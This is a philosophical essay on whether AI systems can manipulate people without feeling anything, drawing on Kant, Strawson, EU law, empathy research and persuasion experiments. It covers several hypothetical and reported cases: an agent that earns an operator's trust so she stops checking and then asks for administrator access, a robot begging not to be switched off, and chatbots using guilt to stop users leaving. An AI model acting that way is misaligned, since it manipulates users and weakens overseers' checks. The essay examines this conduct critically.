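It seems possible to be concerned for someone without respecting her judgement. Parents, doctors and friends often want what is best for someone but are impatient with her opinion of it, and it would be strange to say that they have no concern for her. Concern that includes respect for a person's judgement is a reasonable ideal of friendship, and Irving's concern for Tonya may be defective by that standard. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two separate grounds for thinking manipulation wrong, which correspond roughly to this distinction between respect and concern. The Kantian ground is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails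 to respect their autonomy, and the welfarist ground is that it displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake. Concern for someone's welfare may lead a manipulator to choose a kinder outcome for her, but it does not answer the Kantian objection.

### Levers, means and things to manage

Mills writes that manipulators are interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". They look for reasons that will produce the choice they want, whether or not those reasons justify it, so a bad reason may work as well as a good one, or better.

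The causal diagrams in the previous section treat the customer's guilt as a lever of this kind. Neither the diagrams nor the reward in training records whether she has anything to feel guilty about, so the assistant uses reasons quite literally as levers, which fits Mills's image. However, it would probably not be a manipulator by Mills's definition, which also requires the manipulator to know that the reasons are bad.

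Massimo Renzo connects manipulation with Immanuel Kant's ban on using people merely as means. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, observes that it has proven difficult to say exactly what this ban requires in practice. Renzo suggests that manipulators exploit someone's ability to respond to reasons and turn it against him, rather than switching it off. Ava in *Ex Machina* needs Caleb to think clearly, because her plan depends on him working out how to alter the security system without Nathan noticing.

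Renzo applies the same idea to manipulation for the target's own benefit. If I manipulate you into achieving something you want, I treat your happiness as my end, but I do not treat you as someone free to decide whether and how to pursue it. I can therefore use a person merely as a means while wanting her to be happy. Renzo does require that the manipulator interfere intentionally. Whether a machine could meet that condition depends on whether functional intention is enough, and Renzo seems to have human intentions in mind.

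In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson described what he called the objective attitude, in which we see another person as a thing to manage, handle, cure or train. He contrasted it with the attitudes of ordinary involvement, such as resentment, gratitude and hurt feelings, in which we treat the other person as responsible for what they do. We may take the objective attitude towards someone who is deluded, and sometimes towards anyone at all, for instance to escape the strain of dealing with them.

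Strawson allowed that the objective attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love. A nurse may tenderly steer a confused patient back to bed with whatever story calms him. She is concerned for him but does not try to reason with him, perhaps rightly, because he cannot follow an argument. The attitude becomes objectionable when the person can follow one.

The assistant handles customers without reasoning with them, as someone with the objective attitude would, but this behaviour alone is not enough to ascribe the attitude to it. The nurse could argue with her patient or resent him, and she holds back. If the assistant has no attitudes, it is not holding any back.

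### Whether machines manipulate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several positions on an algorithm that selects a kind of influence that no one intended but that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen it.

One position is that manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind, so the algorithm manipulates. This position easily covers machines, but its defenders need a way to exclude sunsets, which also affect people. The opposite position is that manipulation requires intent and the algorithm has none. In that case, a call-centre worker who tells a customer that everyone will miss her may be manipulating her, but an assistant that sends her the same words for the same commercial purpose is not. A company could then stop manipulating its customers by replacing its staff with software. Defenders of this position also have to explain why functional intention,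 which a system can have, is not enough.

As a compromise, Jessica Pepp and three co-authors propose that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense than people do, and Sven Nyholm speaks of influence that is like manipulation. Both proposals fit the intuition that something is missing when no one is behind the act, but neither settles how much that matters. If the customer has lost the same money for the same bad reason, she may not care whether it was manipulation or something like it.

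Klenk answers that the system manipulates in the full sense if it influences people without concern for revealing reasons to them. A related suggestion attributes the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. This works well for the company that rewarded retention without asking how the system achieved it, but less well if the designers took every reasonable precaution and the system learned to exploit people anyway. Klenk cites other researchers who expect manipulation to emerge in this way, without any human intention that explains it.

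Carroll and colleagues come to the problem from computer science, and describe manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They define intent without reference to consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They find difficulties in building any of the four into a definition:

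| Axis | What it asks | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing the person improve the system's score? | A system with random settings could, by a remote chance, behave manipulatively with no incentive |
| Intent | Does the system act as if planning for the effect? | Nobody agrees how to measure this, but without it accidents would count |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is influencing her? | People may be ignorant of many things about a system, and it is unclear which matter |
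| Harm | Is she worse off than she would have been? | People disagree about which changes are harmful, and some manipulation seems beneficial |

Carroll and colleagues' axes do not include feeling or concern. They also leave out whether the influence reveals reasons, which Klenk thinks is most important. Carroll and colleagues use covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. They argue that people who are aware of an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not.

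Manipulation that works through guilt does not seem to have to be covert. A customer who wants to cancel may see exactly what the assistant is doing, resent it, and stay because she feels bad anyway. This is not persuasion, because she has not meaningfully assented to the influence. It is not coercion either, because she could have cancelled, and coercion, by the definition that Carroll and colleagues themselves take from Allen Wood, leaves the target only one acceptable choice. The natural word for what happened to her is manipulation.

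### The cuckoo in the nest

Biologists use the word "manipulation" without reference to anyone's state of mind. A cuckoo chick that hatches in a reed warbler's nest pushes out the other eggs and soon grows much larger than its foster parents. It begs with a rapid call that sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers wear themselves out feeding it. Biologists say the chick manipulates its hosts, meaning that natural selection has shaped its behaviour to change theirs, to its advantage and at their expense. The chick doesn't need to know what a warbler is or what it feels.

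Chicks with more effective calls got more food and left more descendants, just as the assistant's messages earned more reward when they kept more customers. Both behaviours exist because of their effect on someone else, even if no one planned it. If this is all that "manipulate" means, the assistant certainly manipulates its customers.

The encyclopedia's entry accepts that a morally neutral word may suit studies of how organisms affect one another, but notes that in ordinary conversation the word usually carries a criticism. Nobody criticises the chick, perhaps because it has no mind of the right sort, or because the warbler does not weigh reasons for feeding what is in its nest, so the chick cannot interfere with that weighing. The customer does weigh reasons, and a message that plays on her guilt interferes with this whatever its source. Her complaint is therefore stronger than the warbler's,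 even if the assistant is no more to blame than the chick. If anyone is to blame, it is the people who built and deployed the assistant.

### The rule in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if these techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and so cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the drafters widened the original proposal to include cases where the change in behaviour was an effect but not the intended objective.

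The word "purposefully" fits awkwardly with this, since it suggests that someone or something must have a purpose. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, commented on a draft that already contained the word and proposed interpreting it using three of the four axes: incentive, intent and covertness. They suggested that a system aims at an outcome if it has alternatives, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead to it, and benefits from it. An assistant that makes no predictions would fail this test even if its messages had the same effect as those of an assistant that makes them. Franklin et al. also warned against relying too heavily on covertness, because people often know they are being guilt-tripped.

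In February 2025 the European Commission published its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes as non-binding. The Commission's guidelines place the duty on the companies involved. Providers should not put a system on the market if it is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. For example, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm should take proportionate measures beforehand, such as safe design, technical safeguards and giving users more control. This resembles the philosophical suggestion about careless designers, except that providers have to guard against what the system is likely to do as well as what they want from it.

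*The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a later amendment, signed in July 2026, adds prohibitions to Article 5 of the Act from 2 December 2026, including one on certain realistic AI-generated images. The guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, which takes these additions into account, still gives the same conditions for Article 5(1)(a): a technique of the listed kinds, a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

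In practice, the harm requirement may exclude more cases than any question about intention. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers significant harms that build up over time, but doubts that it will prevent the damage a chatbot can do by reinforcing someone's low mood over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. Financial harm can also count, but a recital to the Act refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts" (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). One unwanted subscription would rarely cost enough to qualify, so the assistant's message would probably escape the ban whatever the assistant intended.

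## Knowing what a person feels without sharing it

The cuckoo chick and the chat assistant can exploit others by doing what has worked in the past. Ava in *Ex Machina* has no past successes to draw on and probably only one chance with Caleb, so she has to work out what he in particular will do. This requires knowing a lot about his mind, and a reader may naturally suspect that nobody could know that much without having feelings too.

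### What a manipulator has to know

To plan for a particular person, a manipulator has to represent what that person believes, wants and feels, and predict how a message would change these and what the person would then do. If Ava tells Caleb that Nathan is a liar before Caleb likes her, he may repeat it to Nathan, but if she waits until he is fond of her, he may keep it to himself. The words are the same either way, so she has to keep track of his feelings to choose the right moment.

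Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to understand behaviour in terms of mental states. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an associative form of it from a causal one. An associative theory of mind links cues directly to behaviour. The assistant might have learned, for example, that customers who mention living alone tend to stay after a message about being missed. A causal theory of mind treats beliefs, wants and feelings as hidden causes of what people do. An assistant that had one would expect the message to work because it makes a lonely person feel guilty.

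The two forms usually give the same prediction. They give different ones when a customer writes that she used to live alone but has just moved in with her sister. A crude association with the words "live alone" would still favour the message, but a causal model would not, because she is probably less lonely now.

### Two kinds of empathy

Knowing what someone feels is different from being moved by it. Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, define cognitive empathy as the ability to infer other people's mental states, including thoughts and feelings. Affective empathy is the ability to be sensitive to others' feelings and experience them vicariously. It includes sympathy for someone in distress and one's own discomfort at seeing that distress. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*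 cites analyses of brain-imaging studies that found a separate brain network for each kind of empathy, though the two interact.

Cognitive empathy is a large part of paying attention to a person. Affective empathy is different from concern, though the two are easily confused. Someone who cannot bear the sound of crying may leave the room instead of helping, and an exhausted nurse may protect a patient's interests while feeling very little. A manipulator who tailors a plan to an individual needs some cognitive empathy, and research on psychopathy is the obvious place to look for people who have it without much affective empathy.

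### The evidence from psychopathy

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that includes callousness, shallow feeling, lack of remorse and superficial charm. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's account of it, first published in 1941, inspired what researchers now call the emotion paradox, the question of how psychopathic people can be so good at manipulating others if they cannot fully grasp emotional experience. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* outlines a common theory that they lack affective empathy but have normal cognitive empathy, so they can understand the people they charm without sharing their feelings.

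Campos and colleagues tested this theory in a meta-analysis that combined 477 records on psychopathy, antisocial behaviour or both, covering 142,692 people. Groups high in psychopathy scored lower than comparison groups by 0.40 standard deviations on affective empathy and by 0.22 on cognitive empathy. These results partly support the theory, since the affective deficit is larger but cognitive empathy is not quite intact.

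Neither gap is large. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 34% of the high-psychopathy group have more affective empathy than the average person in the comparison group, and about 41% have more cognitive empathy.

Antisocial groups, such as offenders, had the opposite profile. They scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than others on cognitive empathy but only 0.11 lower on affective empathy. Since either kind of empathy can be the weaker one, the two are probably not measures of the same ability.

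Campos and colleagues found that interpersonal traits such as lying and manipulativeness went with slightly lower cognitive empathy, the ability to read others (a correlation of −0.16, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). They had predicted something closer to the opposite. Bold, fearless traits had almost no relation to cognitive empathy (0.03). So a readiness to manipulate does not seem to depend on unusual insight into others, although these scales measure how people tend to behave, not how often their manipulation succeeds.

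Part of the cognitive deficit may come from how researchers measure it. Many studies use questionnaires that ask people how well they understand others, and someone who takes no interest in other people's feelings may rate himself low. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, people with more psychopathic traits reported less of both kinds of empathy on a questionnaire. On a performance test, psychopathic traits again correlated with lower affective empathy (−0.35) but had no clear relation to cognitive empathy (−0.04). *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* also reports no significant relation between prisoners' psychopathy scores and their ability to read emotions from people's eyes.

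Willingness to take another person's perspective may matter as well as the ability to do so. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* found that men high in psychopathy scored lower on both sympathetic concern and perspective-taking. After the researchers adjusted for concern, the difference in perspective-taking was no longer significant. Perhaps these men can take someone else's perspective but seldom have a reason to.

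Campos and colleagues suggest that some psychopathic people may understand feelings they do not share through deliberate reasoning, which partly replaces the automatic reaction most people have. They cite a 2016 meta-analysis in which people high in psychopathy had weaker bodily reactions, such as changes in heart rate and sweating, to others' distress, but no significant deficit in judging what the others felt. Other studies found that psychopathic people identify emotions accurately but slowly.

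So a person can probably understand a feeling in someone else without sharing it at the time. But even very callous people want money or status, enjoy some things and get angry. Most have probably been afraid or lonely at some point, and they may draw on those memories when they work out what a victim feels. Studying psychopathy therefore can't show whether something that had never felt anything could understand a victim's feelings.

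### Reading others by simulating them

Simulation theory gives a reason to think that an AI could not know what a person feels without ever having felt it. Philosophers including Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman have defended the theory since the 1980s. On this view, if I want to know how Caleb will take some news, I imagine being in his position, with his beliefs and wants, and attribute my reaction to him. I can predict his jealousy without knowing how jealousy works, because I get jealous too. A machine that had never felt jealous could not simulate his jealousy this way.

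Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from brain damage that impairs both the experience of an emotion and the recognition of it in others. A rare disease destroyed both amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain, in a woman whom researchers call S.M. She feels almost no fear, and in 1994 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported that she had great difficulty recognising it in faces. In 2005, however, Adolphs and other colleagues reported that she did not spontaneously look at people's eyes. When they told her to look there, she recognised fear as well as other people did. Her difficulty seems to have come from where she looked, though she may also have been relying on memories of fear from childhood.

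The main rival to simulation theory is the theory-theory, which Moore and colleagues trace to the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman. They argued that our everyday understanding of minds resembles a scientific theory. Just as physicists posit gravity to explain why things fall, we posit beliefs and desires to explain why people act. Someone with a good enough theory of jealousy might therefore be able to predict what a jealous person will do without feeling jealous.

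People may well use both methods. Even if simulation theory is right about people, a machine could make the same predictions in another way. A language model has learned from a huge number of descriptions of what people felt and what they did next. Many of the writers had felt those things themselves, so the model's predictions may depend on their feelings without depending on any of its own.

A defender of simulation theory could reply that this works only for situations that resemble something in the training text, and that predicting how a person will respond to a new situation requires re-creating their state. But re-creating a state might only require something that plays the same part in producing behaviour. Researchers have found representations of emotions inside language models, and a model could use them to predict people's behaviour whether or not it feels anything.

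### Planning without emotion

A manipulator must also choose what to do with its predictions. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people cannot do this well without emotion. His patient Elliot had lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation for a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he lost his job, his savings and his marriage through a series of terrible decisions. He described all this as calmly as if it had happened to someone else.

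Damasio proposed that past experience attaches bodily feelings to our options. A bad feeling about an option leads us to drop it before thinking it through, so we have fewer to compare. He and his colleagues tested this with a card game in which two decks paid well but lost money in the long run, while two others paid less but came out ahead. Healthy players began to sweat when they were about to reach for a bad deck, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with it, and they learned to avoid the bad decks. Patients with damage like Elliot's did not sweat in advance and kept choosing the bad decks.

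In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players of the same game more closely. They found that most players who chose well could already say which decks were better. This knowledge might therefore have guided their choices, and the sweating might only have accompanied it.

Elliot's case is evidence against the view that understanding people requires feeling. In the laboratory, he could list several ways of handling a social problem and predict how each would turn out. But he could not rank these options, and he remarked afterwards that he still wouldn't know what to do.

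A system trained on a score can rank its options without a body or a bad feeling about the alternatives. The chat assistant can favour whichever message training has linked with the most reward. One could call this preference a primitive emotion, since it serves the same function as the feelings Damasio describes, but it would be about the system's own success. Even if Damasio is right that every planner needs something of this kind, Ava would need only a strong wish to get out, not pity for Caleb.

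### Language models on tests of emotional intelligence

Researchers can test whether a machine can predict feelings by another route. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five tests that psychologists had designed for people. In one item, a man's unpleasant supervisor leaves the workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether the man is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In other items, the test-taker chooses the best way to deal with a weeping colleague or with their own irritation at the boss.

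Each model took each test ten times. On average, the models chose the right answer 81% of the time, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that originally validated the tests. Those people were mostly students and online workers, between 112 and 200 per test. Every model beat the human average on every test.

The models might have seen some of the questions in training, since the full lists for three of the tests are available online. That probably doesn't fully explain their lead, because the questions about regulating one's own emotions are under copyright, and the models' lead on those was as large as on any other test (86% against 56%). Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, which they gave to 467 people along with the originals. The new tests were about as hard overall, and other participants judged that 88% of the new scenarios did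 not closely resemble any of the old ones.

Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate reasoning about emotions, and so with cognitive empathy, but they do not claim that the models feel anything. The results are hard to reconcile with the view that only a creature with feelings could answer such questions.

Influencing someone takes more than answering test items correctly. A test item provides all the relevant information and a short list of answers, with the correct one determined by experts or a theory. A real person may hide what she feels, or not know it herself. Schlegel and colleagues also caution that small changes in wording can disrupt a model's performance, and that all the tests come from Western countries.

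### Planning to change someone's mind

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) object that most tests of theory of mind treat the test-taker as a spectator. They designed a game, MindGames, in which a persuader has to change what another player, the target, believes and then chooses. The players consider three proposals, for example on AI policy, and each proposal affects three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target does not know four of them.

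Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target, who likes safety, fast development and public trust, at first favours C. The persuader tells the target that A would speed up development and that C would make AI less safe, and the target switches to A. If the persuader had added that B would speed up development and increase public trust, the target would have chosen B. The persuader cannot lie, so success depends on finding out what the target knows and values and then leaving out the right facts.

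Guessing seldom works. Of the nine facts, the target must learn two and must not learn two others, and the remaining five make no difference. If a persuader discloses a random fact n times, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never disclosing a harmful fact. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts come up, given that no harmful one does. The product peaks at about 7.5%, when n is 6. The researchers set a slightly higher standard of 10%.

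In the 2025 experiment, the target was a computer program that always chose the best proposal given what it knew. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. The 124 human participants won 29% of their games as persuaders. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did not do significantly better than the 10% standard. But when the screen displayed what the target knew and valued, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%.

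The model was therefore very good at working out which facts to disclose, but poor at first finding out what it needed to know. People asked about everything relevant in about 40% of their games, while no language model in the experiment did so in more than 23%. In their 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues found the same pattern with o3, a later OpenAI model, which won 65% of its games when it could see the target's knowledge and values and 6% when it could not.

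### Persuading people without understanding them

The 2026 paper also tested o3 on people instead of the program, and o3 was much more successful with them. In one experiment the targets played a role with assigned values, and in another they used their own values.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
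| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

With human targets, o3's lead was statistically significant only when it could see their knowledge and values. The samples were also small. The 94% comes from 18 games, and the researchers discarded more than half of the games in both experiments, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit the values on record.

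Still, o3 clearly did better than chance with people whose minds it could not see. When the targets had assigned values that o3 could not see, it asked about their knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game on average, and mostly supplied a lot of information. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have won over the program in only 2% of those games, compared with 51% for the human targets.

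People are easier to persuade than the program partly because they cooperate. Unlike the program, they volunteered what they wanted to know or cared about. When two proposals looked equally good to them, they seem to have been willing to follow the persuader, whereas the program stuck to its first choice. People with assigned values almost never chose worse than the program would have, so most of this persuasion did them no harm within the game. People with their own values could also change their minds about what mattered. In one conversation, o3 seems to have tried to change someone's priorities by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

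Moore and colleagues infer that o3 has an associative theory of mind and that people also have a causal one. They acknowledge other explanations for its failure against the program, such as weak planning over several steps or trouble with such an unhelpful partner. Newer models may also do better. But neither a good score on a test of emotional understanding nor a poor score on a test like MindGames shows whether a model can influence someone. The assistant might never ask a customer whether she is lonely, but many customers will say they are when they explain why they are cancelling.

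## How trust and sympathy move people to act

A customer who tells the chat assistant that she is lonely already trusts it a little. Trust here means relying on someone without checking, and a person who trusts a system expects it to help her. Sympathy is a wish to help someone who seems to be in need, and a person can feel it towards a system. A system that pursues a goal can benefit from either, but they work through different steps and fail for different reasons.

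### From reliable help to an unchecked request

Suppose an operator uses a software agent to look after her company's computers, and the agent would score better if it had administrator access. At first it only has to be useful. It repairs faults and explains what it did, and the repairs hold. She infers that it is competent and will keep behaving well. She has good evidence of its competence but weaker evidence about its future behaviour, because an agent that helps only while helping serves its objective would have the same record. The process stops here if she notices it making mistakes.

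The agent may also remember her deadlines and write something kind after a bad day. She may take this as a sign of goodwill, which competence alone would not suggest. But friendliness can put people off, for instance if it reminds them of a salesman.

Someone who expects goodwill is less guarded. If the agent asks the operator why she is working late, she may reply that she is behind and that her manager never reads the access logs, assuming that the agent will use the answer to help her. The agent has then learned which offer would appeal to her and who is unlikely to object. A question is more likely to put her on her guard if it has no obvious connection with the task. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that chatbots designed to extract personal information got significantly more of it than benign ones, though in that case the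 designers chose the goal.

Trust also leads people to check less, which can be reasonable. Suppose the operator needs 5 minutes to check a repair and loses 100 minutes if she misses a bad one. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad repair is above 5%. If she starts with no idea how reliable the agent is, then by a standard rule the chance that the next repair is bad is 1/(n + 2) after n good ones. After 19 good repairs the chance is below 5%, so she should stop checking.

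The calculation is sound if bad repairs are accidents, but not if the agent can choose when to misbehave, since an agent waiting for her to stop checking would also produce a long run of good repairs.

Finally, the agent asks for administrator access, perhaps so it can make repairs at night. The operator takes this as another helpful suggestion and agrees. The request may fail if it is so much bigger than earlier ones that she starts checking again, or if a second person has to approve it. This looks like ordinary persuasion if wider access would help her and the agent describes the risks truthfully, but it fits the working definition of manipulation if the agent would have asked in the same way however much she stood to lose.

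### What people accept on trust

The largest recent experiments tested only the later steps, within a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and humans persuaded 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy. The AI systems moved people's attitudes 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

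In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people each chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI that made neutral conversation. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds. Compared with people who had the neutral conversation, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. These are small sums, and about four and a half months later the researchers could not detect either effect on a new donation.

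Warmth does not seem to have been the main reason the AI systems succeeded in the policy conversations. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted their messages to about the length and speed of a debater's, the AI systems made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The restriction lowered people's ratings of the arguments by about 12 points out of 100, but lowered their ratings of how well they felt their partner understood them by only about 7. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more successful than those who relied on facts.

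However, people took many of these facts on trust. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People may therefore stop checking what a system tells them even without weeks of reliable help from it, at least when the subject is unfamiliar and the claims come quickly.

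Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI its goal and its method. For the charity, they told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. Such an explanation is ordinary persuasion if the information is true and relevant. The inaccurate claims are harder to classify. A model may make such claims without a plan to mislead, but a persuader that makes claims because they work, true or not, comes close to what Klenk calls indifference.

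Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried to separate manipulation from other persuasion. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or compared two food supplements. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. One version of the instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. The other told it not to deceive anyone but otherwise let it choose its tactics.

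In the policy conversations, Gemini used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it was not. The researchers set the goal in both versions but left the tactics to the model in the second. A separate language model counted the replies that used these tactics, after the researchers had compared its judgments with people's.

The version instructed to manipulate people was often no more effective than the version without those instructions. On investments, both versions led more people than the cards did to change sides and to stake bonus money on their decision, with no significant difference between them. On policy, both led more people to agree to sign a petition. The instructions to manipulate helped in some cases, such as changing people's minds about supplements. On that topic, the version without them was worse than the cards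 at strengthening a view that people already leaned towards.

These results do not measure how much of the influence was manipulation, because Akbulut and colleagues counted any change of mind in the intended direction. They note that a conversation may have helped people understand the investments better than cards did. The effects in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

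### From distress to a concession

Sympathy works only if the system displays distress or need and makes it clear that the person can do something about it. She may then feel guilty if she believes she would harm the system, or protective if she believes she could prevent the harm, and giving in relieves the feeling. But she may not believe the display, or may find it irritating. She may also feel pity and say a few kind words, then do what she had already decided to do.

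A laboratory experiment studied a plea much like that of the software agent that begged its operator not to switch it off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The participants planned a week with the robot and answered its questions. It joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with the rest. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

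The robot begged 43 of the participants not to switch it off and said it was scared that it would not get light again. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not object. The difference is about 28 percentage points, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be between about 13 and 43 points.

Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they had felt sorry for it, and six said they had not wanted to act against its will. Those who switched it off hesitated for 10 seconds on average if it had objected and for 4.7 seconds if it had not. Both findings fit well with the idea that sympathy influenced people's behavior. Leaving the robot on required no sacrifice, though, so the experiment shows only that a plea can persuade people to make a very small concession.

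The robot's earlier friendliness had no significant effect on whether people left it on. People liked the friendly robot more, and liking it more was associated with slightly more stress afterwards. But among people who switched off an objecting robot, those who had met the businesslike version hesitated for 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for those who had met the friendly one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from a businesslike robot was harder to make sense of. A system can apparently win sympathy without first building a warm relationship.

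The influence in this experiment came from the researchers, who wrote the robot's plea to be left on. An operator in another room controlled the robot. An honest report of fear would give someone a reason to leave a robot on. This robot's report was false and influenced people through pity, so the plea was manipulative, even though the robot had no goal that staying on would serve.

### Staying after goodbye

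AI companions are chatbots that companies market as friends or partners. Some users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the chatbot a chance to object. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps after short conversations. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained an emotionally manipulative tactic, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or implying that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

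They then tested five such replies on 1,161 people who had chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. When they said goodbye, the chatbot sent either a friendly farewell or one of the manipulative replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the replies or a more neutral goodbye, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

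| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

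The last reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", is the clearest appeal to sympathy. It kept people in the chat longer than an ordinary goodbye did, but less than any other tactic, and many who read it said they would leave the app. A statistical analysis of people's reported feelings found no sign that guilt made them stay, whichever reply they got. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promise to say one more thing. Anger led people to send more messages, many of which were probably complaints.

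For each tactic, the researchers also read 50 conversations in which the person had written back. Among those who answered the plea of need, 54% replied politely and 21% reacted with discomfort or hostility. One participant reassured a chatbot that said it feared being alone again. Across all the tactics, three quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. So a display of need can lead people to show some consideration without changing their plans.

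The researchers fixed the replies in the experiments, but it is less clear who chose them in the apps. The companies benefit from longer use because they earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, but De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for these tactics or training produced them. Users can create the characters in some of the apps, so they may also have influenced how some of them talk. Most of the replies count as manipulation under the working definition, since they use guilt, pressure or curiosity to keep someone talking when she has just said that she wants to go. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed.

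Akbulut and colleagues also found that participants were less likely to adopt Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear. This is only a correlation, and Gemini may have used such appeals mostly on people who were already resisting. The result is still consistent with the companion experiment's finding that telling people they ought to feel bad is a poor way to persuade them.

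The robot's plea succeeded with almost a third of the people who heard it, partly because the robot was in front of them and they would have had to press its button themselves. It was also easier to imagine that being switched off would harm the robot than that a goodbye would harm a chatbot. Leaving the robot on took no effort, while staying in a chat takes time. Guilt also usually depends on closeness, as De Freitas and colleagues note, and 15 minutes is too short for much closeness to develop. Someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year might respond quite differently.

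### The feeling behind the display

In the robot experiment, the researchers wrote the plea in advance, so it did not come from any fear in the robot. Researchers also scripted the manipulative replies in the companion experiments. The language model in those chats may have had states that resemble emotions, but it did not generate the words that kept people in the conversation.

Gemini and Claude wrote their own messages, so one cannot rule out that something like a feeling influenced the wording. But the people who read the messages saw only the words, which would have looked the same coming from a source without feelings. Caleb in *Ex Machina* could also judge Ava's face and voice, but even these were only evidence of what she felt.

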